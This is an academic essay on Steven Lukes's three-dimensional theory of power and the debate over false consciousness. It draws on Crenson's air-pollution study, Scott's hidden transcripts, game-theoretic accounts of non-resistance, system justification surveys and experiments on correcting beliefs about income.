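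On this *two-dimensional* view, the conflict may be covert, but a researcher must still be able to observe it. Interests include policy preferences and grievances, including the grievances of people shut out of politics. If the researcher finds no grievance, he or she presumes that people agree with the way things are. Bachrach and Baratz added that perhaps only a philosopher could tell whether such a consensus was genuine.

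### Lukes: grievances that never form

Lukes thinks this account is incomplete. He argues (p. 28) that the most insidious use of power is to prevent people from having grievances by shaping their "perceptions, cognitions and preferences" so that they accept their place in the existing order. This is the *third dimension of power*. People may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, think it natural, or believe that God ordained it.

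Lukes also argues that this can happen without anyone deciding to do it. For a long time, the black residents of Baltimore had not even tried to enter city politics. Lukes thinks the inactivity of leaders and the sheer weight of institutions helped to keep them from trying, and that a study of the mayor's choices would miss most of this influence.

Where power prevents grievances, the conflict is *latent*. The interests of the powerful clash with the real interests of the people they exclude, and the two sides would want different things if the excluded became aware of their own.

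| View | What the researcher studies | Conflict | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl (one-dimensional) | Who gets their way in important decisions | Open | Policy preferences shown in politics |
| Bachrach and Baratz (two-dimensional) | Decisions, and how issues are kept from reaching one | Open or covert, but observable | Policy preferences and grievances |
| Lukes (three-dimensional) | Decisions, control of the agenda, and the shaping of beliefs and wants | Open, covert or latent | Expressed preferences and real interests |

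A 2010 blog post, *Lukes on power*, objects to the word "dimensions", which suggests quantities that vary independently and add up to a total. The post instead compares the three forms of power to tools in a toolkit. This comparison is better, since a company might buy votes one year and keep an issue off the agenda the next.

Lukes holds that power is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people with different values will keep disagreeing about how to apply it. He also says that his claims about power are open to refutation. One can hold both positions, although critics have called them incompatible. We decide partly by our values whether breathing smoke counts as a harm worth studying. Once we have decided that, whether a steel company kept a town from discussing its smoke is a question of fact.

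### Polsby's objection and the double requirement

Nelson Polsby, another political scientist in Dahl's camp, had attacked the idea of real interests in 1963. He argued that if analysts may assign real interests to a class, they can charge it with "false class consciousness" whenever it disagrees with them. Suppose a researcher predicts that factory workers will support a tax on large fortunes, but they vote against it. If the researcher can reply that the workers are deluded, no vote could disprove the prediction.

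Polsby also argued that every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not happen, and he thought it inappropriate for outsiders to pick out the ones they consider important when the residents don't. Raymond Wolfinger added that if, according to a theory, people left to themselves would make a certain demand, and they don't make it, the reason could be that someone's power stopped them or that the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

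Lukes replies that failing to show that someone exercised power doesn't prove that nobody did. This is correct, but the same reply could be used to defend any accusation. His better answer, on pages 43 and 44, is that a claim about power has to meet a double requirement.

1. There must be evidence for the relevant counterfactual, that is, for the claim that B would have thought, wanted or acted differently without A's power.
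2. There must be an identified mechanism by which A prevented this, whether by acting or by failing to act.

In an open conflict, we can infer from the losing side's demands what would have happened without the exercise of power. If a mine owner wants a twelve-hour day, the miners want eight hours, and the owner wins, we can assume that the miners would otherwise have worked eight. But if the miners ask for nothing, we need indirect evidence of what they would otherwise have wanted.

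The double requirement answers Polsby because a claim can fail either part. A researcher who says the workers voted against the tax because they were deluded would have to say who misled them and how, and give some reason to think they would otherwise have voted for it. If similar workers in towns without a dominant employer also oppose the tax, that counts against the researcher's claim.

Lukes points out that two powers may each be enough to produce the same result. If a landlord and a priest both teach tenants that rents are sacred, removing the landlord may change nothing, even though he was exercising power. Lukes therefore allows a counterfactual in which every sufficient cause is removed at once. This is reasonable, but a theorist whose claim fails the test can always suppose that another power was at work. To keep the claim testable, he has to name that power and give evidence of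 it.

### The air in Gary and East Chicago

Lukes's main example is *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by Matthew Crenson, who wanted to know why some American cities took so long to make dirty air a political issue. Crenson first showed that neither the level of pollution nor the population's social make-up could fully explain the differences. He then compared two equally polluted neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations. East Chicago passed a law to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

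US Steel had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity. By Crenson's account, the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue of air pollution from coming up for a long time, because people anticipated how it would react. When activists did raise the issue, they could not get the company to take a position. One recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", and said that a fight might at least have accomplished something. Gary eventually passed a law under the threat of state or federal action. Crenson argues that US Steel influenced even the law's content without acting on it.

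East Chicago had several steel companies, so none of them dominated it as US Steel dominated Gary. But it also lacked Gary's strong party organisation, so comparing the two cities could not show which difference mattered. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. The pollution issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power. A strong party also tended to hold the issue back, because clean air does not yield the specific benefits that party machines like to hand out. Where industry had a reputation for power, though, a strong party improved the issue's chances, since the party could use it to bargain for influence with industry. If Gary followed this pattern, its strong party should have helped the issue, which makes the party a less likely explanation for the thirteen-year delay.

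Lukes reports in a note on page 155 that the highest of Crenson's correlations was 0.61 and most were between 0.20 and 0.40. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, one of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation between cities. Lukes concedes that, strictly speaking, Crenson offers highly plausible hypotheses that the evidence supports only weakly. He also mentions Kenneth Newton's suggestion that some forms of American city government are bad at dealing with air pollution, whoever the local employer is.

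Even so, Lukes thinks Crenson meets the double requirement. Other things being equal, people would rather not be poisoned, and comparable cities where industry was less powerful got laws against pollution sooner or more easily. The company's power worked through its reputation and its refusal to be drawn into a debate.

### Changed wants or expected defeat?

Lukes places Crenson's study on the border between the second and third dimensions. It is mainly about how an issue stayed off the agenda, the kind of question Bachrach and Baratz wanted studied. But Crenson goes further by studying what a company failed to do, by treating power as something an institution can have, and by suggesting that such power can stop people from making demands at all. Crenson writes that local institutions and leaders may have considerable control over "what people choose to care about".

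His evidence from Gary supports a more modest conclusion. The activists cared about the air and said so, but could not make progress. Others probably kept quiet because they expected to lose or feared for the town's jobs. Like workers who rightly expect a strike to fail, none of them need have been mistaken about anything.

Lukes's argument for the counterfactual counts against the claim that US Steel changed what Gary's residents wanted. He is confident that they would have preferred clean air because nearly everybody does, including people who never say so. But if they wanted it all along, US Steel had not removed that preference and had only made it seem pointless to express.

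Crenson would have needed to know what ordinary residents thought in private to show that the company had changed what they wanted. Suppose that 80% of households in East Chicago had told an interviewer at home that the smoke was a serious problem, but only 40% in Gary had said so, although the air was just as bad. That would suggest that the company affected how people saw the smoke. If 80% had said so in both cities, Gary's residents would have stayed quiet in politics because they expected to lose. Crenson's 51-city analysis used interviews with political leaders, which can't show which explanation is right.

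Both explanations could also be true, one after the other. If no politician will raise the issue of smoke, newspapers give it little coverage, and people who hear nothing about it may gradually come to think of smoke as part of the weather. Crenson seems to have something like this in mind when he says that limits on what a city decides may "stunt the political consciousness of the local public". This is plausible, but he would need measurements from several dates to show that it happened.

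### Evidence from the caste system

Few cases offer a similar neighbouring city for comparison. Pluralists such as Polsby could also argue that people who accept a hierarchy simply have different values from the researcher. Lukes takes this objection seriously and suggests looking at what people do when the power over them weakens, as Gramsci did with the churches in the French Revolution, or when they see a chance to escape a low position. He applies this test to the Indian caste system, which outsiders have often described as resting on genuine agreement.

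According to the sociologist M. N. Srinivas, low castes frequently rose within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rituals of the Brahmins, the highest caste, although this was forbidden in theory. Lukes argues that they were acting against the official belief that caste is hereditary and unchangeable, even though they may have accepted the hierarchy by seeking a higher place in it.

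He thinks mass conversion is more telling. At various times large groups of Untouchables, at the bottom of the system, left Hinduism for Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. In 1956 B. R. Ambedkar led many of them into Buddhism. (Caste lines survived among Indian Christians and Muslims, so the escape was often incomplete.)

These conversions are good evidence that not everyone agreed with the caste system, but weaker evidence for the third dimension of power. People who leave as soon as they can may have rejected their status all along and hidden the fact. Lukes wants to show that power led them to internalise their status, so he needs evidence that they sincerely accepted it and then stopped accepting it when that power weakened.

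His evidence from village elections fits his argument better. Somjee studied one village and found that respect for age, caste cohesion and the importance of family status declined gradually over five successive council elections. People who had only been pretending might have stopped at the first election, whereas beliefs usually take longer to change. But fear can also fade slowly, so the finding favours Lukes but is not conclusive.

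### Who can be said to exercise power

The required mechanism may involve inaction, and the people responsible may not know what they are doing. Lukes therefore needs a way to distinguish power from mere causes. On pages 57 and 58 he argues that attributing power to someone means holding them at least partly responsible. They must have been able to act differently and, if they did not know what effects they were having, to find out. A company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists failed to discover the danger. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful.

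This limits how much of the Marxist tradition Lukes can adopt. Marx thought employers shared their workers' illusion about wages, so Lukes would have to ask whether employers as a group could have recognised the illusion and organised things differently. If they could not, the illusion is an effect of the economic structure rather than an exercise of power, however much it benefits employers.

In 1974 Lukes says little about how power changes what people want. He mentions control of information, the mass media and socialisation on page 27, but does not explain how they work. *Lukes on power* makes a similar complaint, that he comes closer to analysing the word "power" than to explaining how some groups get it and use it. The complaint matters because Lukes himself insists on a mechanism. The only mechanism he traces in detail is US Steel's reputation, which affected what people expected to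 achieve more clearly than what they wanted. The 2005 chapters discuss other mechanisms, including the upbringing of women as John Stuart Mill described it.

### The 1974 test of real interests

Under Lukes's 1974 definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. Lukes then had to say what those interests are, and on pages 36 and 37 he approached the question by asking whether A could ever exercise power over B in B's real interests.

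Suppose a health officer closes a contaminated village well and the villagers object. Can the officer be exercising power over them in their own real interests? Lukes considered two answers. The first is that the officer can, but only until the villagers recognise that closing the well was good for them. The second is that people have a real interest in running their own lives, so overriding their objections can't be in their interests. Lukes was attracted by the second answer but leaned towards the first, because the second would count almost every kind of influence as power.

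Lukes saw that the first answer could give tyrants an excuse, so he adds that identifying B's real interests is "not up to A, but to B". B has to choose under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power, for example through democratic participation. The health officer may predict that the villagers will come to agree, but they may not, and only they can confirm the prediction.

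Lukács gave no weight to people's continued disagreement with the party. Under Lukes's test, if people refuse when they are free of A's power, their refusal counts against the claim that A knew their interests.

The test is hard to apply. In Gary, we would have to ask what residents would choose independently of US Steel. If we imagine that the company leaves, the air improves but the jobs go, and we learn nothing about how residents would like to combine clean air and jobs. If we imagine that it stays and promises not to punish anyone, residents may not believe it. The most useful case to imagine is probably one in which every steel town has to meet the same standard, so that Gary can't lose its mills to a town that allows more pollution. Lukes comes close to this in 2005, when he writes on page 148 that the steelworkers' real interest was to make clean air and employment compatible, and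 that this would require controls throughout the country.

The test's result therefore depends heavily on which conditions the researcher chooses to imagine. Lukes admits in a note that the test needs a sustained account of autonomy, which he does not supply. Some rival tests rely less on imagined choices.

### What Lukes changed in 2005

By 2005 Lukes thought the 1974 definition was a mistake. He redefined power as an agent's ability to bring about significant effects, by advancing the agent's own interests or by affecting other people's interests for better or worse.

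Power is therefore a capacity, which its holder may never use. Lukes had earlier equated power with its exercise, an error he now calls the "exercise fallacy". The correction fits the case of Gary, where the company seldom needed to act. It also fits journalists under an authoritarian government who censor themselves before any official has threatened them. But it makes the double requirement more important, because otherwise one could attribute every silence near a powerful company to the company's power.

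Lukes also withdrew the claim that power over others always harms them. Parents, teachers and orchestra conductors have power over people who often benefit from it, and a law that makes drivers wear seat belts may do them good against their wishes. He reserves "domination" for power that works against people's interests by constraining their choices and preventing them from living, in Spinoza's phrase, as their "own nature and judgment dictate". Showing that someone shaped a want is therefore not enough to show domination. Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor's example of children who come to like the foods they were fed. Their culture formed the taste, but nobody would say that it dominates them.

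A further mistake was to treat each person as having a single set of interests, and power as a relation between one A and one B. A steelworker has an interest in his lungs, another in his wages, and perhaps another in keeping the respect of workmates who think complaining about smoke is soft. If he says nothing about the air, he may be knowingly giving up one interest for another. Lukes's revision helps us see such trade-offs, which makes it harder to infer false consciousness when someone accepts a harm.

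Lukes also became more flexible about real interests. On page 148 he says that what counts as a real interest depends on the researcher's explanatory purpose, framework and methods, all of which need to be justified. He says there is no final list. Material interests may be the right ones for explaining why workers accept capitalism, while a study of secluded women might look at basic human capabilities. This is more honest than pretending that one test settles every case, but it concedes a point to Polsby, because two researchers with different frameworks could look at the same contented workers and disagree about whether anything had harmed them. Each would have to say in advance which interest was at stake, and why it mattered to the workers as well as to the researcher.

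Lukes still defends the phrase "false consciousness" but gives it a narrower meaning. On page 149 he says it refers to the power to mislead, not to privileged access to the truth. His examples include censorship, disinformation and making arrangements look natural when they could be different. He insists that this power is always partial and cannot produce Marcuse's one-dimensional man.

An advantage of the narrower meaning is that we can often check whether people have been misled. If a town's newspaper suppresses the smoke readings, anyone with an instrument could correct the residents' false beliefs. But the narrower meaning fits mistaken beliefs better than distorted desires. A man who still wants his next new car after reading the advertisers' memos is no longer misled about where his desire came from. To say what, if anything, is wrong with the desire, Lukes needs an account of the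 man's interests.

Lukes kept the third dimension, and the last chapter of the 2005 edition defends it against James Scott, who thinks that the dominated hardly ever consent, and Jon Elster, who doubts that rulers can deliberately produce such consent. A third edition, published in April 2021, keeps the earlier texts and adds chapters called "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension". The new material develops the theory and illustrates it with empirical cases. Such cases can show how power might shape what people want, but testing whether it did still requires a comparison like Crenson's, with evidence of what people said in private.

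## The case that the dominated are not deceived

Charles Tilly's checklist of why subordinates comply has six separate answers, and only one is that they are unaware of their true interests. Przeworski's account of class compromise fits another, that they get something in return. Other sceptics about false consciousness mostly argue that people resist where their superiors can't see it, that they are afraid, or that they can't act together.

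### Hidden transcripts

James Scott lived from 1978 to 1980 in a village of about seventy households in Kedah, a rice-growing state of Malaysia. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) he gives it the pseudonym Sedaka. Large farmers there had begun to hire combine harvesters, and poorer families lost harvest wages they had relied on. The poorer villagers stayed polite to the large farmers in public, but among themselves they called them stingy and told stories about how the richest had got their land. Sacks of rice went missing at night. Groups of women who transplanted seedlings for wages hinted that they might not work for farmers who used the machines, but they never announced a boycott and gave in when the farmers threatened to hire outsiders.

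Scott counts foot-dragging, feigned ignorance, false compliance, pilfering and arson as politics. In his view they are the weapons of people who have few others. An observer who looks only for petitions and riots will conclude that these people are content.

Scott (1990), in *Domination and the arts of resistance*, extended the argument to slaves, serfs, untouchables, colonial subjects and prisoners. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) describes this book as less empirical than the one on Sedaka but no less insightful. Scott calls what rulers and subordinates say and do in front of each other the *public transcript*. The *hidden transcript* is what subordinates say in the slave quarters, the tavern or the kitchen. Some of it becomes public in disguise, as anonymous rumours, songs, jokes and folktales. Historians have mostly had only the public transcript, and both sides had reason to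 fill it with deference, subordinates to avoid punishment and rulers to look secure. The records would therefore suggest consent even if there had been none.

Scott distinguishes a thick and a thin version of false consciousness. In the thick version, people actively believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, they merely think the order they live under is natural and inevitable. He rejects both for the societies he studied. Against the thick version, he cites what slaves and serfs said among themselves. Against the thin version, he says subordinates have often imagined a world with the ranks reversed or abolished, and have sometimes rebelled to bring it about. These rebellions nearly always failed, so if subordinates misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

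This last argument is weaker than it looks, because uprisings are rare and the people who joined them were presumably the most hopeful, so we learn little from them about those who stayed at home. In Sedaka, many of the poor thought that nothing could stop the machines. Scott replies that people can think something inevitable without thinking it just, as farmers do with a drought. That is a good argument against the thick version, but the thin version is only the claim that people are resigned. A better defence of the villagers is that they were probably right that nothing could stop the machines.

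Private talk can mislead too. In The Conversation's interview *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, Scott agreed that dividing people into the dominant and the dominated is too simple. He said that every layer of a group has hidden transcripts, and that even ordinary politeness can misrepresent our opinions. A tenant who admired the landlord might hide it in the tavern because his neighbours would despise him for it, so even if all the talk there was bitter, it wouldn't show that everyone felt that way.

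### Whether the rulers' ideas reached the ruled

Scott draws several times on *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), by the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner. They accept that ruling classes have had ideologies but argue that these mainly influenced the ruling classes themselves. Medieval landowners wanted to keep their estates in one piece, so Christian teaching on marriage and legitimate birth mattered a great deal to them. Most peasants had little to pass on, and the Church had trouble teaching them even the basics of its doctrine. Early factory owners believed in self-help and free markets, but many of their workers did not. By the late twentieth century, schools and television could reach everybody, but Abercrombie and his colleagues think the upper classes no longer had a coherent set of beliefs to spread. They explain obedience mostly by what Marx called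 the dull compulsion of economic relations, meaning that people go to work because they need to eat.

Lukes thinks this is effective evidence against the view that a shared ideology held these societies together. It counts less against Marx's later account of the wage, in which the illusion comes from the form of payment and nobody has to preach it. Peasants who ignored the bishop's theology may still have believed that God had made some men lords, but few of them left any record of what they thought.

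Scott also cites Paul Willis's *Learning to Labour* (1977), a study of working-class boys at an English school. The boys did not believe that hard work and qualifications would get them good jobs. They mocked their teachers, left school as soon as they could, and took much the same factory jobs as their fathers. Their defiance helped keep the factories supplied with labour, even though the school had not fooled them.

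### Preference falsification

Fear can produce the same public agreement as belief. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argues that when many people misreport their preferences under social pressure, each person sees only how the others behave in public and so overestimates how many support the existing order.

Suppose ten tenants all privately detest their landlord and differ only in how many others must be protesting before they dare to join. One will protest alone. Two will join once two others are protesting, and the remaining seven need three, four and so on up to nine. The first tenant protests and nobody follows. Now suppose one of the two who were waiting for two companions becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She joins the first, the next tenant sees two people protesting and joins them, and this continues until all ten are protesting, though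 none of them has changed their mind about the landlord.

Kuran used this model to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable until 1989 and then fell within months. In a survey of East Germans soon afterwards, about three-quarters said the peaceful revolution had taken them completely by surprise. If Kuran is right, many of them had held a false belief that helped keep the government in power, but it was a belief about their neighbours' opinions. Telling them how many others agreed with them might have brought them into the streets much earlier.

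Kuran thinks this pressure changes private opinion too. If nobody dares to criticise an institution, people stop hearing the arguments against it, and children may sincerely accept what their parents only pretended to accept. *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness* (Kogelmann 2024) therefore cites Kuran's chapters on the Soviet Union and the caste system as explanations that appeal to ideology. Even if people were lying in 1950, their grandchildren may have meant the same words in 1990.

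### A strike that nobody joins

People who are neither deceived nor afraid to speak may still do nothing. Heath (2000), in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior*, argues that people can rationally keep up an arrangement that harms them all, even after someone has pointed out the harm. He thinks critics who recognise this will insult people less and give them less reason to assert their independence by rejecting the criticism.

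Suppose a mill has 100 workers. Each worker who strikes loses $200 in wages and adds $5 to the yearly pay rise that the owner grants to everybody, strikers or not. If all 100 strike, each gains $500 and loses $200, so each is $300 better off. Everyone in the mill knows these figures.

A worker who joins the strike raises her own pay by $5 and loses $200, so she ends up $195 worse off than if she had stayed at work, whatever the others do. The same is true of the other 99, so nobody strikes, and each misses out on $300 that they know they could have had. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does best by not cooperating, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated.

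The situation changes if workers care what their workmates think of them. Suppose a worker who works through a strike loses friendship she values at $3 for each person on the picket line. She then does better by striking if at least 66 others do. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. A full strike and no strike are both stable, and workers need some assurance that enough others will strike.

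| What one worker does | Nobody else strikes | All 99 others strike |
|---|---|---|
| She strikes | −$195 | +$300 |
| She works, and her workmates don't mind | $0 | +$495 |
| She works, and her workmates shun her | $0 | +$198 |

The philosopher Michael Rosen thinks that oppressed majorities are often in one of these two positions, since a single rebel risks a lot and changes little. Barrett, in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, agrees that this explains many cases but says Heath has not shown that it explains the vast majority. Barrett also points out that correcting people's beliefs can change the game they are playing.

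Suppose the owner has convinced the workers that the mill barely breaks even, so they think each striker would add only $1 to the pay rise. They would expect a full strike to leave each of them $100 worse off, and nobody would want one. If somebody then publishes the accounts, the workers have a strike worth organising, provided they would shun strikebreakers. Otherwise they are back in the prisoner's dilemma and still won't strike. Workers can act on some other discoveries without organising. A worker who learns that the dust in the mill is killing her has a reason to leave whatever the rest do.

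The owner can also mislead workers about one another. In one of Barrett's examples, the police persuade two prisoners who are friends that they are enemies, and each then informs on the other. A rumour that the night shift are strikebreakers could turn the mill's workers against one another in the same way. The workers would know exactly what they wanted but would still act on a falsehood that benefits the owner. The philosopher Allen Buchanan concludes that explanations based on ideology and on collective action complement each other, and Kogelmann finds this convincing.

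Heath's argument explains why people don't act, but not why anyone would tell a friend or an anonymous survey that the arrangement is fair. The mill workers lose nothing by complaining at home, so we would expect them to complain often. If they instead sincerely defend the owner there, we need another explanation.

### An Appalachian valley

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is probably the best-known study on the other side. Gaventa studied a coal valley on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky, where a London company had owned most of the land since the late nineteenth century. The people were poor and the company paid little tax, yet for long periods hardly anyone challenged it. Miners had fought the coal operators in the early 1930s and lost to evictions, blacklists and armed guards. Gaventa argues that people came to expect defeat because they had lost repeatedly. They stopped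 talking about what they could not change, and in time many stopped thinking that anyone could change it.

The valley's miners also voted heavily for Tony Boyle, the corrupt president of their union, when the reformer Joseph Yablonski ran against him in 1969. Some of those votes may have come from fear, and others from fraud, rather than from loyalty to a man who was harming them. The miners depended on the union for their pensions and medical care, and a federal court later threw out the election because of widespread irregularities.

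The sequence Gaventa describes is plausible, and it would explain why the same valley could rebel in one generation and keep quiet in the next. Records support his account of the coercion and the defeats, but what people thought afterwards is harder to establish. When residents began to organise over land taxes and strip mining in the 1970s, they may have been recovering a grievance they had lost, or acting on one they had kept to themselves for forty years. Even so, Lukes notes that Scott accepted the book as support for both the thick and the thin version of false consciousness, although Scott thinks both are generally untenable.

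### Which side the caste evidence supports

Lukes's evidence from India helps the sceptics more than he acknowledges. Some low castes rose by taking up Brahmin customs, a process called Sanskritisation. Their rise is evidence against the thin version of false consciousness, though not by itself against the thick one. Lukes also quotes Srinivas as saying that such groups wanted to rise in the esteem of friends, neighbours and rivals, and they usually did so after they had become richer. People can want their neighbours' esteem without thinking that their neighbours' standards are right, and Tilly's list includes the pursuit of esteem as a separate item.

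The mass conversions of Untouchables fit Scott's account at least as well as Lukes's, but they don't show what those who didn't convert believed. If a tenth of the Untouchables in a district converted, the other nine-tenths may have been devout, frightened, or doubtful that a new religion would get them better treatment. Lukes needs evidence about this larger group to support his account.

### Lukes's reply to Scott

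Lukes accepts most of Scott's evidence but argues that it describes one of several responses to domination. Scott opens his book with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply to a great lord "and silently farts". Lukes asks about the unwise peasants, who may bow without any hidden contempt.

One of his two main complaints is that Scott took his cases mostly from slavery, serfdom and similar systems, where coercion was open and people had places to talk away from their masters. Scott himself says that the more obviously people are forced to comply, the less they need to persuade themselves that they wanted to. If so, Scott has looked where willing compliance is least likely. He allows that people may accept a low position if they expect to rise out of it, but he treats this as a rare exception. In a modern democracy, where many people hope that they or their children will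 rise, the exception could cover much of the population.

The other complaint is that Scott admits the public record alone cannot show whether a serf praised his lord from prudence or conviction, yet assumes prudence in doubtful cases. This is Polsby's objection in reverse. Examples of deference cannot refute a theorist who treats all deference as a tactic, just as they cannot refute one who treats it all as a sign of conditioning.

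Prudence and conviction can also exist in the same person. Scott rejects the idea that if people wear a mask for long enough, their faces grow to fit it, and he prefers his own account. Lukes, following a critic named Farber, sees no reason to choose between the two. A servant might despise her mistress's temper, steal sugar from the pantry and sincerely believe that God wants servants to obey.

Lukes thinks religion shows how many attitudes lie between consent and resignation. He cites Friedrich Nietzsche's story of how the slaves of the Roman Empire made virtues of their weakness, calling their impotence goodness of heart and their lowliness humility. Nietzsche's slaves are as calculating as Scott's, but they come to believe in the morality they have invented. Lukes says this history is stylised and polemical, and it illustrates a possibility but is not evidence about actual slaves.

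Lukes is right that Scott has not ruled out sincere consent. But showing that such consent is common, or that power produced it, would take a different kind of evidence.

### Do disadvantaged people defend the system more?

Psychologists have tried to find such evidence with surveys. According to *system justification theory*, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, people want to think well of themselves, their group and the social system they live in. The January 2026 article *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* describes how these motives are usually compatible for privileged people but often conflict for disadvantaged ones. For example, a poor woman who defends the system has to explain why it has treated her badly.

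In 2003 Jost and his colleagues suggested that disadvantaged people might relieve this conflict by defending the system even more strongly than privileged people do. They supported this prediction, now called the *status-legitimacy hypothesis*, with American survey data. For example, people on low incomes were more likely than richer people to say that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard. If the hypothesis were generally true, it would be a serious problem for the sceptics. A collective action problem cannot explain why people at the bottom would approve of the system more than people at the top, and fear could explain it only if those at the bottom were more afraid of the interviewer.

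The largest tests have not supported it. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, combined two long-running American surveys with the World Values Survey, totaling 151,794 respondents. Across years and countries, the average effect was mostly either the opposite of the prediction or practically zero. The entry *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance* in FORRT's replication database lists Brandt's paper as a failed replication of the 2003 study.

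Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, surveyed 12,788 people in 66 samples from 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder according to their money, education and job. They also answered four sets of questions on whether society is fair, whether they trust the government, how much confidence they have in institutions such as the courts and the banks, and whether differences in status are legitimate. People at the top of the ladder rated legitimacy higher than people at the bottom did, by about 15% of the scale. The researchers also tested eight conditions that might reverse this relationship, including inequality, civil liberties and low self-esteem. Some weakened it, but none reversed it.

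These results refute the hypothesis as a general rule, but some findings still support it. In New Zealand, people of Asian and Pacific Island descent rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did, but they did not rate the political system as a whole any more highly. *Social position and economic system justification in Canada* suggests why findings might conflict. If marginalised people suffer more than others for challenging the system, they may have a stronger motive to accept it. But a person who fears punishment has a reason to pretend to accept the system, and Kogelmann points out that this does not explain why anyone would actually believe in it.

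The surveys also support the sceptics less than they might hope. If people at the bottom saw through the system and those at the top believed in it, we would expect a gap much larger than 15%. In the 30-country data, someone on the second rung and someone on the eighth would differ by only about a tenth of the scale. Some low-status people evidently do think the system is legitimate. Brandt and colleagues found that among low-status participants, beliefs about social mobility went together with seeing the system as legitimate, which fits the exception that Scott thought was rare. Kogelmann was sceptical of explanations by ideology until he read research showing that disadvantaged people sometimes hold beliefs that seem contrary to their interests, a modest claim that still holds despite the failed replications.

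A survey can record that a cleaner thinks her society is fair, but not whether she is wrong, so it cannot show that she is deceived. It is also uncertain what people mean by their answers. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) reports that people of every status endorsed the American system's ideals more to promote an ideal system than to legitimise the actual one. Low-status participants were more likely to notice the gap between the two. So a woman who agrees that hard work should bring success may be criticising her country rather than defending it.

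The people in these samples are also very different from Scott's serfs. In the 30-country study, most participants were students, the average age was 25, and participants placed themselves on the sixth rung on average. On the main measure of whether society is fair, the average answer leaned slightly toward "no".

### What happens when people learn the facts

*The Role of Income in System Justification* notes that people tend to place themselves in the middle of the hierarchy whatever their actual position. A poor man who thinks he is average holds a false belief about his own situation, and that belief might affect his politics. Researchers can correct the belief in an experiment, but they can't undo a lifetime of upbringing there.

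Guillermo Cruces, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Martin Tetaz published such an experiment in 2013. They asked people in Greater Buenos Aires where their household stood in the income distribution, then told a randomly chosen group of them the correct answer. Those who had overestimated their position wanted more redistribution after learning where they really stood. In this case, a false belief had reduced support for a policy that would probably have benefited them.

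Christopher Hoy and Franziska Mager (2021) ran a similar experiment with more than 30,000 people in ten countries, and their results were less encouraging for anyone who hopes to change politics by correcting beliefs. People who learned that they were poorer than they had thought did not become more supportive of redistribution, and became less concerned about inequality. Hoy and Mager suggest that people use their own standard of living as a benchmark. Someone who finds her life tolerable and then learns that she is poor by national standards may conclude that being poor is not so bad.

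Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and a colleague (2015) showed Americans online information about income inequality and taxes. Many more then called inequality a serious problem, but their views on most taxes and benefits barely moved, partly because they did not trust the government to do anything useful. Support for the estate tax, however, roughly doubled when people learned that only a tiny share of estates pay it.

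These experiments come closer than any survey to the relevant counterfactual, since random assignment shows what people would want if they knew one more fact. But the researchers only correct an error; they don't change who holds power. Someone who believes in deep conditioning can say that a few minutes of information cannot undo a lifetime of schooling, but they should then say how much information would.

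The experiments also do not show who, if anyone, produced the error. Cruces and his colleagues found signs that people judge their rank by comparing themselves with those around them, who mostly have similar incomes. The mistake may benefit the rich, but they need not have caused it. Opposition to the estate tax is a better candidate for false consciousness, because wealthy families paid for much of the campaign against what opponents called the "death tax". To make the case, one would have to show that people who heard more of the campaign came to overestimate their own chances of paying the tax.

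## How power could shape what people want

Rich Americans gain when other people overestimate their chances of paying the estate tax. But that gain can't have caused the mistake, because the mistake has to come first. Explaining a belief by its benefit to rulers therefore requires a *feedback mechanism*, a process by which the benefit helps to produce the belief or keep it going. Philosophers call this type of explanation *functional*.

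### Rosen's objection

In *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), Michael Rosen attacked the theory of ideology for claiming that societies produce the false beliefs they need in order to survive. He accepts that people can have false consciousness and that a critic may sometimes know better than they do. Rosen (2000) restates the argument in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*. Herzog (1997), in *Review of On Voluntary Servitude*, sums up Rosen's verdict on the whole theory as "a spectacular mess".

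Rosen takes a comparison with biology from G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history. "Giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves" is a functional explanation. It is a good one because we know that giraffes with longer necks left more offspring, who inherited the necks. Cohen called this kind of supporting account an *elaborating explanation*. Rosen says that Marxists have no such account for societies.

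Marxists could reply that a society maintains itself, as a single animal does. Rosen would allow this if it led to good explanations that other theories could not match, but he finds no good evidence that societies generally produce the beliefs that preserve them. He thinks Marxists often infer this without such evidence. They argue that because capitalist societies are oppressive and their members accept them, the members must have false consciousness, and the society must have produced it. Both inferences are doubtful. People may comply because they can't coordinate, and they can pick up false beliefs from many sources.

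Something like natural selection might still work on whole societies. In a hypothetical group of 100 kingdoms, half teach that God appointed the king. In each generation, 10% of these pious kingdoms collapse, as do 30% of the others. After five generations, about 30 pious kingdoms and 8 others are left, so nearly four in five of the survivors teach a doctrine that suits their kings. This would explain why such kingdoms are common, but not why their people believe the doctrine, which a theory of false consciousness is supposed to explain.

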